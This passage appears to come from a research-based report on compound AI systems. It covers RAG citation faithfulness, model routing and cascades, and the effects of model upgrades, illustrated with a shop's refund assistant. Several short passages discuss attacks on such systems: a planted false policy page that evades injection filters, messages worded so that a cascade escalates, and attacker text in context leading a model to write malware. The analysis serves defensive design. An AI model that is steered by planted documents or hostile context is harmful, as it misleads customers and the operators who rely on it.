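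Those products have since changed, so the 2024 figures are out of date. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives little reassurance, though it tested a different task, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while STARA, a research system that some of the authors had helped build, reached 83%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws it should have found. Readers can't catch such omissions by checking the citations, because the missed laws aren't cited.

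The answer key also had gaps. Government lawyers had spent months compiling it, but on one topic alone they had missed programmes or laws in five states that STARA found. Corrections of this kind raised STARA's score to 92%. That score isn't comparable with the other tools' scores because the researchers concentrated the corrections on STARA's apparent errors.

Courts continue to receive false citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The rise is partly because more people use AI. Afane and colleagues note that the incidents reported earlier came largely from consumer chatbots, so the total doesn't measure how often legal RAG systems make errors.

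AI assistants had similar trouble with the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and included attributing false statements to a broadcaster. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. This gap suggests that much of the problem was in how a product handled its sources. All four companies have since released newer models, so these figures may be out of date.

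### Did the model use the passage?

These studies measured whether answers were correct and citations supported them. To study faithfulness, researchers have to change the documents and see what happens.

Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They copied a few words of each answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited, then ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage for the same statement 57% of the time when the passage was relevant and 12% of the time when it was random. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the 57% as an upper figure for current systems, but it comes from one model in a test designed to provoke such citations.

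A later version of the test found lower rates. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) compared each result with a run with nothing planted. On four sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model moved its citation to the planted words between 2.9% and 14.8% of the time. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman programme, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. This shows that the citation was unreliable, but not that the model answered from its weights, because the answer may still have come from the article about Ledger.

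Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' own searching for the test, and their study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. Still, rewarding correct answers does not directly reward a model for citing the passage it used.

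How models produce citations may explain part of the problem. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and the citation process could run in parallel with the process that produced the answer. The experiment used one small model and questions about single facts, so larger models may work differently.

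Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers came from the retrieved passages. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from its weights if it repeated the original.

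Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from the model's weights rather than the retrieved passages. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which had about 15 billion parameters. The four larger models cited a passage for at least 89% of the answers that came from their weights, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in determining whether an answer came from retrieval.

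The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. A model that rejects an impossible date may simply be showing good judgement. None of these models is close to the best of 2026, and the method only covers facts with numbers in them.

Abbas and colleagues argue that software that checks whether a passage supports a statement can't detect this fault. That is true by definition when the passage matches what the model learned in training. If the policy gives 30 days and the model also learned 30 days, the citation passes the check whether or not the model used the passage. Their experiment is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because the edited passages contradicted the learned answers. A good checker should have detected the mismatch,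 but the small checkers they tested did no better than chance.

### False documents

A model that follows its documents will also repeat their mistakes. In one test by Abbas and colleagues, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model answered that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967, with citations. In 220 cases the model could give the original figure without any documents, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of them.

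The experiment is a reasonable stand-in for a planted document, except that the researchers changed every passage. A real attacker may manage to add only one, which the model would receive alongside accurate ones. The attacker's document also doesn't need a hidden instruction. If a page gives a false refund period of 300 days, an injection filter has nothing to find, and the model can cite the page accurately.

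Larger models sometimes flagged the changes. In about a quarter of cases, the largest one gave the false value but also flagged it as doubtful, for example by adding that a date seemed unusually high. The shop could send such cases to staff, but it shouldn't rely on these warnings, because a false refund period of 45 days would look ordinary.

Most bad documents are probably honest mistakes, such as an old policy that nobody removed. The shop can reduce both risks by limiting who may add documents, giving each policy an owner and an expiry date, and moving old versions out of the search and into an archive. Retrieval makes these controls possible, since staff can't put an expiry date on something a model learned in training.

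### Removing a passage to test its influence

Developers can also test whether a passage mattered by taking it away. For a statement $s$, a question $q$ and a set of passages $A$, the influence of passage $a_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \log p(s \mid q, A) - \log p(s \mid q, A \setminus \{a_i\})$$

One way to test whether a statement came from a retrieved passage is to remove the passage and measure how much less probable the model's statement becomes. *The Deterministic Horizon* applies this idea to an assistant that checks compliance with regulations. For example, a citation to paragraph 7 of a document counts as valid only if removing that paragraph changes the assistant's conclusion.

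The test can miss a passage that influenced the answer. If the shop's refund limit appears in both its terms and its FAQ, removing one leaves the other, so the model is just as likely to state the limit. The same happens if the model could have stated the limit without the passage, even if it used the passage this time.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well removing passages separates answers that came from the passages from those that came from the model's weights. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it with.

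Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without all the passages worked better, averaging 0.79. But that comparison mainly detects whether the model already knew the answer, not whether it used that knowledge. When the researchers used it to flag suspicious citations, more than half of the flags were wrong.

Changing a passage is more informative than removing it, because the old and new values lead to different answers. The shop can do this without access to the model's weights. It could copy its policy, change 30 days to 21 everywhere, and test the assistant on refund requests for kettles delivered 25 days ago. If the assistant still approves the refunds, it isn't following the policy it cites. The test shows how the assistant tends to behave, but it can't show what happened in a particular past case.

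### What an auditor can learn from a citation

Suppose an accountant asks why the shop refunded the cracked kettle, and the saved decision cites a particular version of the refund policy. If the shop kept the retrieved passages and their dates, she can confirm that this version was in force, that the model received it and that it allows a refund after nine days. This shows that the refund complied with the policy as cited, provided the kettle really arrived cracked. She has to search the collection herself to rule out an exception that the retriever missed.

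The citation doesn't show that the policy caused the decision, so it passes only part of the test of traceable knowledge. The full test requires identifying the document that supplied a statement, not just one that supports it. If the policy's limit changes to 14 days, a model that relied on the passage will change its decisions, but one that relied on a general idea of how shops behave may keep approving refunds after 30 days and citing the new policy for them.

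The shop can store the time limit as a number of days in a field and have ordinary code compare it with the delivery date, so the source of the number is certain. Code can't decide as easily whether a faint scratch counts as damage, so the assistant can show the passage it cites to a member of staff, who can decide whether it applies.

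## Should each job go to a different model?

The refund assistant's router picks a model for each customer's message. The shop could instead send every message to the strongest model it can afford, even a simple question about when the warehouse opens. Developers usually mix models to save money, but Drexler also expected specialisation to make a system safer.

A router picks a model before any model has answered, so it has to predict from the request alone how well each one will do. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer seems inadequate. It can judge an actual answer, but the developer pays for both models whenever a request is escalated. A developer can also permanently assign a job, such as labelling messages "refund", "delivery" or "other", to a small model trained for it. This removes the need to choose a model for each request, but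 somebody has to train the small model and retrain it when the job changes.

### Quality minus cost

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe a router's goal as picking the model $m$ that gives request $q$ the highest value of

$$U(q,m) = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_m(q) - \lambda\,\tilde{c}_m(q)$$

where $\hat{p}_m(q)$ is the router's estimate of the probability that the model will answer correctly, and $\tilde{c}_m(q)$ is the model's cost, rescaled so that it can be compared with a probability. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where only accuracy matters, to 1, where only cost does.

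Suppose the shop's large model has a 96% chance of handling a message correctly and costs 1, while its small model has a 90% chance and costs 0.05. When the weight on cost is $\lambda = 0.05$, the large model scores 0.862 and the small one 0.853, so the message goes to the large model. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 0.764 and 0.805, so it goes to the small model. If the shop keeps raising $\lambda$, the router eventually sends everything to the cheapest model. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves this for a similar formula.

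One simple way to estimate the probabilities is to turn the message into a vector, find the most similar past messages, and count how often each model handled those correctly. This needs a record of past messages with known results for every model, which a new shop won't have.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Unless the shop changes how it measures quality, a router that follows the formula will give a mistake with a customer who has a burned hand the same weight as a mistake with one who wants a receipt.

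### The arithmetic of a cascade

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made cascades popular at a time when the fees for different language models could differ by a factor of 100. A small trained model scores each answer, and software accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold or tries the next model if it isn't. The software also works out the best order of models and the threshold for each. In the most favourable result, FrugalGPT matched the accuracy of the best single model at 98% lower cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a worked example in which FrugalGPT matched GPT-4 at one-fifth of its cost.

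Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per request and the large one 20, and 70% of requests stop at the small model. Every request pays for the small model and 30% also pay for the large one, so the mean cost is

$$1 + 0.3 \times 20 = 7$$

units, before the cost of scoring the answers. Sending everything to the large model would cost 20. If only 20% of requests stopped at the small model, the mean cost would be 17. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) makes this objection to cascades: small models often fail on complex tasks, and every failure triggers a full run of the large model.

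The calculation also leaves out answers that the cascade wrongly accepts. If the cascade makes extra mistakes on a fraction $w$ of requests, compared with using the large model throughout, and each mistake costs $L$ units, the mean cost is

$$7 + wL$$

With $w = 5\%$, the saving disappears once a mistake costs 260 units. If the large model costs 2p per request and the small one 0.1p, the cascade saves 1.3p per request, and mistakes cancel that saving if they cost 26p each. One extra wrongful £38 refund in about 2,900 requests would also use up the whole saving. The shop could set a stricter threshold, but if only half of the requests then stopped at the small model, the mean cost would rise to 11 units.

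*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that sending every question straight to a large model, Qwen3 235B-A22B, beat most cascades once a mistake cost more than $0.10, provided the cost of waiting for an answer was low. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which outperformed Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, including some where a mistake cost $10,000. Llama was a poor choice by itself but unusually good at checking its own answers. For the first model in a cascade, recognising its mistakes therefore matters more than making few of them.

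Developers have tried several ways to recognise mistakes without training a separate scorer. AutoMix has the small model check its own answer, and another method generates several answers and escalates if they disagree. Agreement is poor evidence that an answer is correct when a model repeats the same mistake.

Cascades can work well for grading other models' answers, where software needs only a score or a choice. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades that began with a small decision model matched the best language-model judge on seven sets of examples at 6% to 47% of its cost.

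### How well do routers choose?

Early routers mostly chose between a small model and a large one. RouteLLM, from 2024, learned to do this from preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, later compared ten routing methods, using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. One part of the test used 20 small models of similar size, so the only aim was to be right more often. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) brings the scores together:

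| How the model was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, the weakest router listed | 61.3% |
| The best single model for every question | 68.0% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A model that got the question right, if there was one | 91.6% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, since one router beat it easily and still did worse than a single good model. The best router scored almost as well as picking one model for each set of questions. It had probably learned to tell maths questions from programming questions, but not to predict which model would get a particular maths question wrong.

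Li and colleagues also tested routers on 13 leading models with very different prices, where GPT-5 was the best single choice. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. FrugalGPT's method did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. A commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it picked from its own list of models, which may partly explain the gap. These savings are much smaller than the 98% from 2023, but routers could still cut a large company's bill by almost a third.

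Lu and colleagues tested 21 methods of choosing a model for each request on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. The simple method of looking up similar past requests came second overall. Even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an ideal router that always picked a model with the correct answer when there was one. Some of that gap could be luck, since with enough models one may guess right. But when the researchers judged each model by the majority of ten answers on one benchmark, 93% of the gap remained.

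Ten times as many training examples, larger encoders (the models that turn requests into vectors) and more thorough training didn't close the gap either. They raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need to use part of a model's answer before it chooses, which would make it more like a cascade.

Routers could also choose worse when messages are unlike anything in their training data. *ICL-Router* (2025) tested its router, which chose among eight open models, on kinds of task it had trained on and kinds it hadn't. Accuracy fell from 76.3% on the familiar tasks to 66.5% on the unfamiliar ones. But the accuracy of random choice also fell, from 57.9% to 49.4%, so the unfamiliar tasks were mostly harder, and the router's lead shrank only from about 18 points to 17. A plain language model used as a router beat random choice by about four points on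 both kinds. These results are encouraging, but the unfamiliar tasks were still standard benchmarks, and a shop's customers may write messages that resemble no benchmark.

### ChatGPT's router

The best-known router chose models for ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the new default as a "single auto-switching system", which could send harder questions to a slower reasoning model. Users complained that GPT-5 seemed too reserved and professional. Within five days OpenAI let them choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying customers. Users had complained about the new model's manner, but the restored menu also let them bypass the router.

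OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record how the company then withdrew automatic switching in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 launches with automatic switching, and paying users can still pick a model |
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching ends for Free users and for Go, the cheapest subscription |
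| 17 March 2026 | For paying users, automatic switching moves into a settings menu |
| 14 September 2026 | It ends for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety |

OpenAI said the December change was meant "to maximize choice". Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report that this made the fastest and cheapest model in the series the default for hundreds of millions of people. The Decoder argued that people wrongly expect a faster answer to be a better one, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise.

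By December 2026, most ChatGPT users were choosing how long a model thinks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol covers four levels from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses a different model. Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna at both of their levels. OpenAI had also been making quick and slow answers more alike. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says choosing more effort should feel like giving the model extra time, not like switching to a different mode.

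ChatGPT therefore now assigns models mainly by what a customer pays, and only slightly by what the customer asks. Business customers can still let ChatGPT decide when to think for longer. In *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, Sood (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, the agents that work between conversations, now pick a model for each task and can use several on one job. One reason routing suits agents better than chats is that users don't generally want to choose a model for every step of an overnight job.

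OpenAI published no accuracy figures with these changes, so the history is weak evidence of how well its router worked. It shows that a router can be unpopular or unnecessary even if it saves money, especially once one model can adjust how much reasoning it does.

### Small specialists or one general model?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that developers should go further than routing and give most of an agent's work to small models. It defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition.

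Its main argument is that agents use very little of what a large model can do. Most calls in an agent are repetitive and narrow, such as filling in the fields of a tool call, and long prompts keep the model to that task. A small model trained on the same task should then be good enough, and running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain a small model in a few GPU-hours and train it on one message format so that it rarely produces another.

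Running an agent also generates data for training a smaller model. The shop could record its large model's inputs and outputs when it labels messages, remove confidential details, keep the examples from cases that ended well, and train a small model on them. With enough examples, the small model could take over the labelling.

As evidence, the paper cites models such as Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calls. Much of this evidence comes from the reports that introduced the small models, and several comparisons are with older large models. The paper still recommends large models for jobs that need general reasoning or open conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default, with large ones only for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgement.

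The position paper also sets out the opposing view, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any task involving general language. This view is compatible with using small models for easy jobs. If both models label 99.5% of messages correctly, the shop gains no accuracy from the larger one. But the remaining messages may be the ones that matter, such as one from a customer who asks for a refund, mentions a burn and wants to know whether the kettle is safe to use. A model trained only on typical refunds will have had few such examples.

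One general model is also easier to maintain. If the shop uses a router, a small drafting model, a large drafting model and a separate checker, it has four sets of prompts and tests to maintain, and changing any of them can disrupt the others. When the shop adds a new reason for refunds, it has to collect new examples and retrain its specialist models, whereas a general model may need only a new line in its prompt.

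Falling model prices strengthen the case for using one model. If both of the shop's models became ten times cheaper, its cascade would save 0.13p per request instead of 1.3p, but a wrongful refund would still cost £38. One extra wrongful refund in about 29,000 requests would then cancel the saving. A company with billions of requests might still want the cascade, but a small shop probably wouldn't.

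Small models can also be bad at the job their developers intend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes models that make quick choices instead of writing text. In one cascade, such a model reportedly cut the cost of judging answers by 70% to 80% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. But an independent test of another, CLM-v0.1-8B, found that it did no better than guessing on two of the benchmarks. Testing only for consistency would have led to choosing this model, because it changed its decision in just 0.02% of cases when the testers swapped the order of two answers, against 22% for an ordinary language-model judge.

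There is little evidence of what developers choose. The position paper says that agents usually send all their requests to one general model, a practice it argues against. Pan and colleagues, Databricks and Datadog report how many models a system or company uses, but not how many of them are small specialists.

### Narrow roles and narrow abilities

Giving a general model only one job narrows its role but not its abilities, because it could still do other jobs if asked. Part of Drexler's safety argument depends on narrow abilities, but the usual way to build an agent narrows only the role. The shop's drafting model may handle nothing but refunds, yet it can still write malicious software if an attacker gets the right text into its context.

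Routers and cascades do almost nothing to limit what a system can do. Both usually choose among general models, and a cascade passes its hardest requests to the most capable one, so the system as a whole has every ability of its strongest model. An attacker may even be able to word a message so that the small model fails and the large one takes over.

Small specialist models come closer to having narrow abilities. A classifier that can return only one of five labels can't write anything, so its ability is narrow. Small language models are a less clear case, because developers usually make a specialist by giving a small general model some extra training, which teaches it the job but may leave most of its other abilities in place. In that case, the model's size limits what it can do more than its training does.

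That limit also weakens with time. The position paper reports that SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier at understanding language, calling tools and following instructions. A developer who relies on a small model being unable to do something dangerous would have to test for that ability again in every new generation.

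Removing abilities can also make a component less safe. A model that has no information about electrical faults can't explain how to cause one, but it also can't recognise when a customer describes one. This is a particular problem for checkers, which need information about the harms they are meant to detect. It would make sense to use limited models for the components that act and a strong model to check them, though giving the checker access to the payment tool would undo much of the benefit.

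For many components, a narrow interface matters more than a narrow ability, as with CaMeL's quarantined model. A router that can output only five labels can at worst return the wrong one, whether it is a tiny classifier or the most capable model available. Specialisation becomes useful when that interface fails. If a programmer later connected the router to the shop's email system by mistake, a general model could send customers convincing fraudulent emails, while the classifier could send only a label such as "refund".

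### Which model answered?

When a system picks models automatically, users may also not know which one it picked. In March and April 2026, OpenAI introduced two smaller models that took over when ChatGPT users reached their usage limits, and neither appeared in the menu of models. ChatGPT can still switch models at a limit. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but most people have no reason to ask halfway through a conversation. Customers of the refund assistant don't have a menu of models. The shop could save the model's name with each decision, so that staff investigating a bad refund know which model to test.

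Automatic switching can protect people too. In 2025 OpenAI's router sent sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. In October OpenAI began sending them instead to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them just as well and answered faster. OpenAI kept this safety switching when it dropped other automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers. Protecting people is a better use of routing than saving money, because sending an ordinary message to the stronger model by mistake does little harm.

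A router built to save money makes the opposite kind of mistake, and the evidence suggests that routers are worst at the requests where the choice matters most. On one of Lu and colleagues' benchmarks, 14% of the questions could be answered by at most three of the nine models. On those, routers fell 66 points short of the ideal choice, compared with 7 points on the easier questions. The researchers found that routers favour models that are good on average, even when a different model would have been right. Their benchmarks tested accuracy on exam-style questions, not sensitivity to danger, so the problem could be much larger or smaller for a shop.

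The message about the cracked kettle shows how this might happen. Nearly everything in it resembles an ordinary refund request, so a router that matches messages to similar past ones would send it to the small model, which might fail to address the burned hand. The shop could use ordinary code to send any message that mentions an injury straight to staff, before the router runs. A list of words such as "burn" and "cut" would miss some injuries, so the shop could also send every message that the router finds hard to label to the large model, at an extra cost of 1.9p each.

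## Can one component be changed without disturbing the rest?

When a better drafting model comes out, the shop can switch to it by changing the model's name in one line of its program. The new model's messages will probably still fit the old schemas. But the shop wrote its prompt, its checks and some of its code around the old model's behavior, and the new model may work worse with them. This dependence, in which changing one component alters how well the others work, is called entanglement.

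Suppose the shop tries two models with two prompts and scores each pair by the percentage of refund cases it decides correctly. The figures are invented:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 80 |
| New model | 84 | 93 |

A developer who changed only the model would lose six points, and one who changed only the prompt would lose ten. Both would probably undo the change, although making the two changes together gains three points. If the effects simply added up, the new pair would score $90 - 6 - 10 = 74$. The gap between that prediction and the real score measures the entanglement:

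$$93 - 74 = 19$$

Whether the new prompt is better than the old one depends on the model. It is ten points worse with one model and nine points better with the other. The shop can easily test all four pairs of prompt and model, but a system with five parts and three versions of each has $3^5$, or 243, combinations.

### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave the founding account of this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is the extra work that a software shortcut creates later. They argued that machine learning adds debt that programmers can't find by reading the code, because it comes from the way data and models interact. They called their main principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how much the others matter. If the shop's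 retriever starts returning five passages instead of two, the unchanged order record may have less influence on what the drafting model writes.

Improving one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose the drafting model gets 10% of cases wrong and the checking model catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of cases end up wrong. A better drafting model gets only 6% wrong, but its errors are harder for this checker to spot and half of them get through, so 3% of cases end up wrong. Replacing the drafting model can also cause errors if the checker was tuned to correct a mistake the old model often made, because the checker may keep applying that correction when the new model hasn't made the mistake.

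Sculley and colleagues also warned about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a component's output without its owner's knowledge. The shop's purchasing team might have a program that scans the assistant's logs and sends complaints to suppliers whose goods customers often report as "damaged". If a new model writes "damaged" where the old one wrote "unclear", suppliers will get more complaints even though the number of kettles arriving broken hasn't risen. The developers can't test for this if they don't know the program exists. Restricting access to the logs would force the purchasing team to ask for access first.

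An unstable data dependency is an input that changes over time, often because someone else controls it. Even an improvement to such an input can make a system's decisions worse. Suppose one courier marks parcels "delivered" when they reach a collection point, so the shop has told its drafting model to ignore that status from that courier. If the courier starts using "delivered" only for parcels that customers have received, the model will still ignore it and may refund customers who already have their lamps. The shop could keep a frozen copy of some inputs, such as a list of product categories, until it has tested a new version, but a frozen delivery status would be useless.

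Feedback loops arise when a system influences the data it later learns from. If the shop trains its next model on the current assistant's decisions, a valid claim that the assistant refused becomes an example of a correct refusal, unless the customer appealed. A loop can also run through the outside world. Customers may learn that the word "cracked" brings a quick refund and start using it for other faults, which changes the messages every later version receives.

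The last problem is glue code, which is what Sculley and colleagues call the code that connects general-purpose components. They thought it might make up at least 95% of a mature system. The shop's glue code might remove a polite sentence that the old model always puts before its data, or retry whenever a reply contains a certain apology. Either would tie the program to that model's quirks. The usual remedy is to put each component behind a common interface, which keeps this code in one place.

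*Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, by Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, describes a similar problem in newer systems, where the instructions for a task are tightly bound to details of how computers run it. Their prototype separates the two, and it finished some workflows up to 3.4 times faster in early tests.

### The same prompt with a newer model

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and measured little, but there are now measurements for language models. Tursio sells a search product that turns questions into database queries, using an average of 33 model calls per question. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less, so it left out the sorting that a question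 about "the last three months" implied. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's software couldn't read. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

Tursio had built those tests around prompts that already worked with the old model. Such tests can reveal what a new model breaks but not what it does better.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for both improvements and regressions when one model replaces another. They asked three successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

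| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
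| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade, including those that raised the average score, made the answers to some questions reliably worse. The last drop shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might never notice these differences, but they would affect a program that expects an exact format. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent, so a shop's routine requests would probably change less.

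Behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify is especially easy to lose in an update. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that, after an update, performance got more than 20% worse on 5.9% of requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for requirements included in it. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 14% less likely, on average, to mention customer support. If the shop's assistant has always ended refusals with the helpline number, the shop may not realise that its prompt doesn't include that instruction.

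Differences between providers can be much larger. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses, rather than admitting it doesn't know, on factual questions it fails to answer correctly. In its results from October and November 2026, the rate ranged from 4% to 59% across leading models. A developer who reaches such models through one gateway can switch between them without changing the interface.

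Suppose customers ask the shop 200 questions a month that its model can't answer, such as whether a kettle will work on a boat's power supply. At those rates, one model would guess 8 times and another 118 times, and a schema with a text field for the reply would accept every guess. The real numbers would differ, because a model that knows more can answer more of the questions, and a prompt can tell it to pass the rest to staff. But a shop that never needed that instruction with its old model might need it after the switch.

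An old prompt sometimes works well with a new model. The software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that two candidate models couldn't reliably produce the required format. Of the ten remaining set-ups, seven clearly answered more questions correctly than the old model did, using almost the same prompt. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model from 2024, so its replacements had enough extra ability to make up for a prompt written for a different model. Reusing a prompt is more likely to lower accuracy when the old and new models are similar in strength.

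### Models that disappear

A programmer can keep using an old version of a software library for years, but a model on a provider's servers becomes unavailable the day the provider shuts it down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models but may give only two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Tursio had a year to move off GPT-4-32k. It switched to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then said it would shut down in three months.

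Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public GitHub code for changes that moved applications away from retired models, and estimated that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Many of those applications may not have been in use. Among the late changes that two people checked by hand, 40% were repairs and 45% looked planned, with no mention of a breakage.

Longer notice seems to reduce late changes. When Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice of three shutdowns, between 86% and 98% of changes were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. But the link is weak, since 97% were late for one OpenAI model with six months' notice.

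Some applications failed without an error message. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, because its code gave that answer by default when the model didn't respond. The refund assistant would have a worse version of this fault if its code treated a missing reply from the checking model as approval.

In 94% of cases the developers had written the model's name directly into the program's code. Changing it was usually quick, but systems with more parts needed more work. The median change added 6 lines to applications that only sent prompts, 63 to agents with tools and 155 to those with retrieval. It added 693 lines to applications whose model had been given extra training, since that training is lost with the model. The median was 20 added lines for applications that already had a layer of software between them and their models and 8 for those without one, although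 Kim argues that such a layer makes the change smaller. This may be because larger applications are more likely to have the layer. Having it didn't make developers act sooner either.

Programmers often admit to shortcuts in code comments, and researchers have counted these comments as a measure of technical debt. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) examined 998 such comments from files collected in January 2024. Prompts were the most common subject specific to language models, at 6.6%.

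Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 159 language-model projects with as many older machine-learning projects. Developers admitted technical debt in nearly the same share of code comments, 3.95% in the language-model projects and 4.10% in the older ones. Some of the debt was of a new kind, such as code waiting for a change to someone else's library. Developers had removed the first piece of debt in only 4.2% of the files that had any. The counts are rough, because 44% of the flagged comments that were checked weren't about debt. They also leave out entanglement that no programmer has noticed, so they are only weak evidence that language-model systems are no harder to maintain.

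### Tuning the parts together

If parts work well only in combination, developers can stop perfecting them one at a time and tune them together. Lee and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\Phi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu\big(\Phi(q_i),\, m_i\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the whole system with all its settings, $q_i$ is one of $N$ practice requests, $m_i$ is whatever is needed to mark the result, such as the right answer, and $\mu$ is the score. For the refund assistant, $\mu$ might be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

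You can't tell from a score of 0 which component was at fault. In a single neural network, you can use calculus to work out how each internal number affected the result, but this doesn't work through a database or a search engine. DSPy, a programming library from 2023, instead runs the system many times and keeps the records of runs that scored well. It then puts each component's part of those records into that component's prompt as worked examples. A later DSPy method, MIPROv2, also has a model write alternative instructions. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) explains that MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which combinations of instructions and examples to try next.

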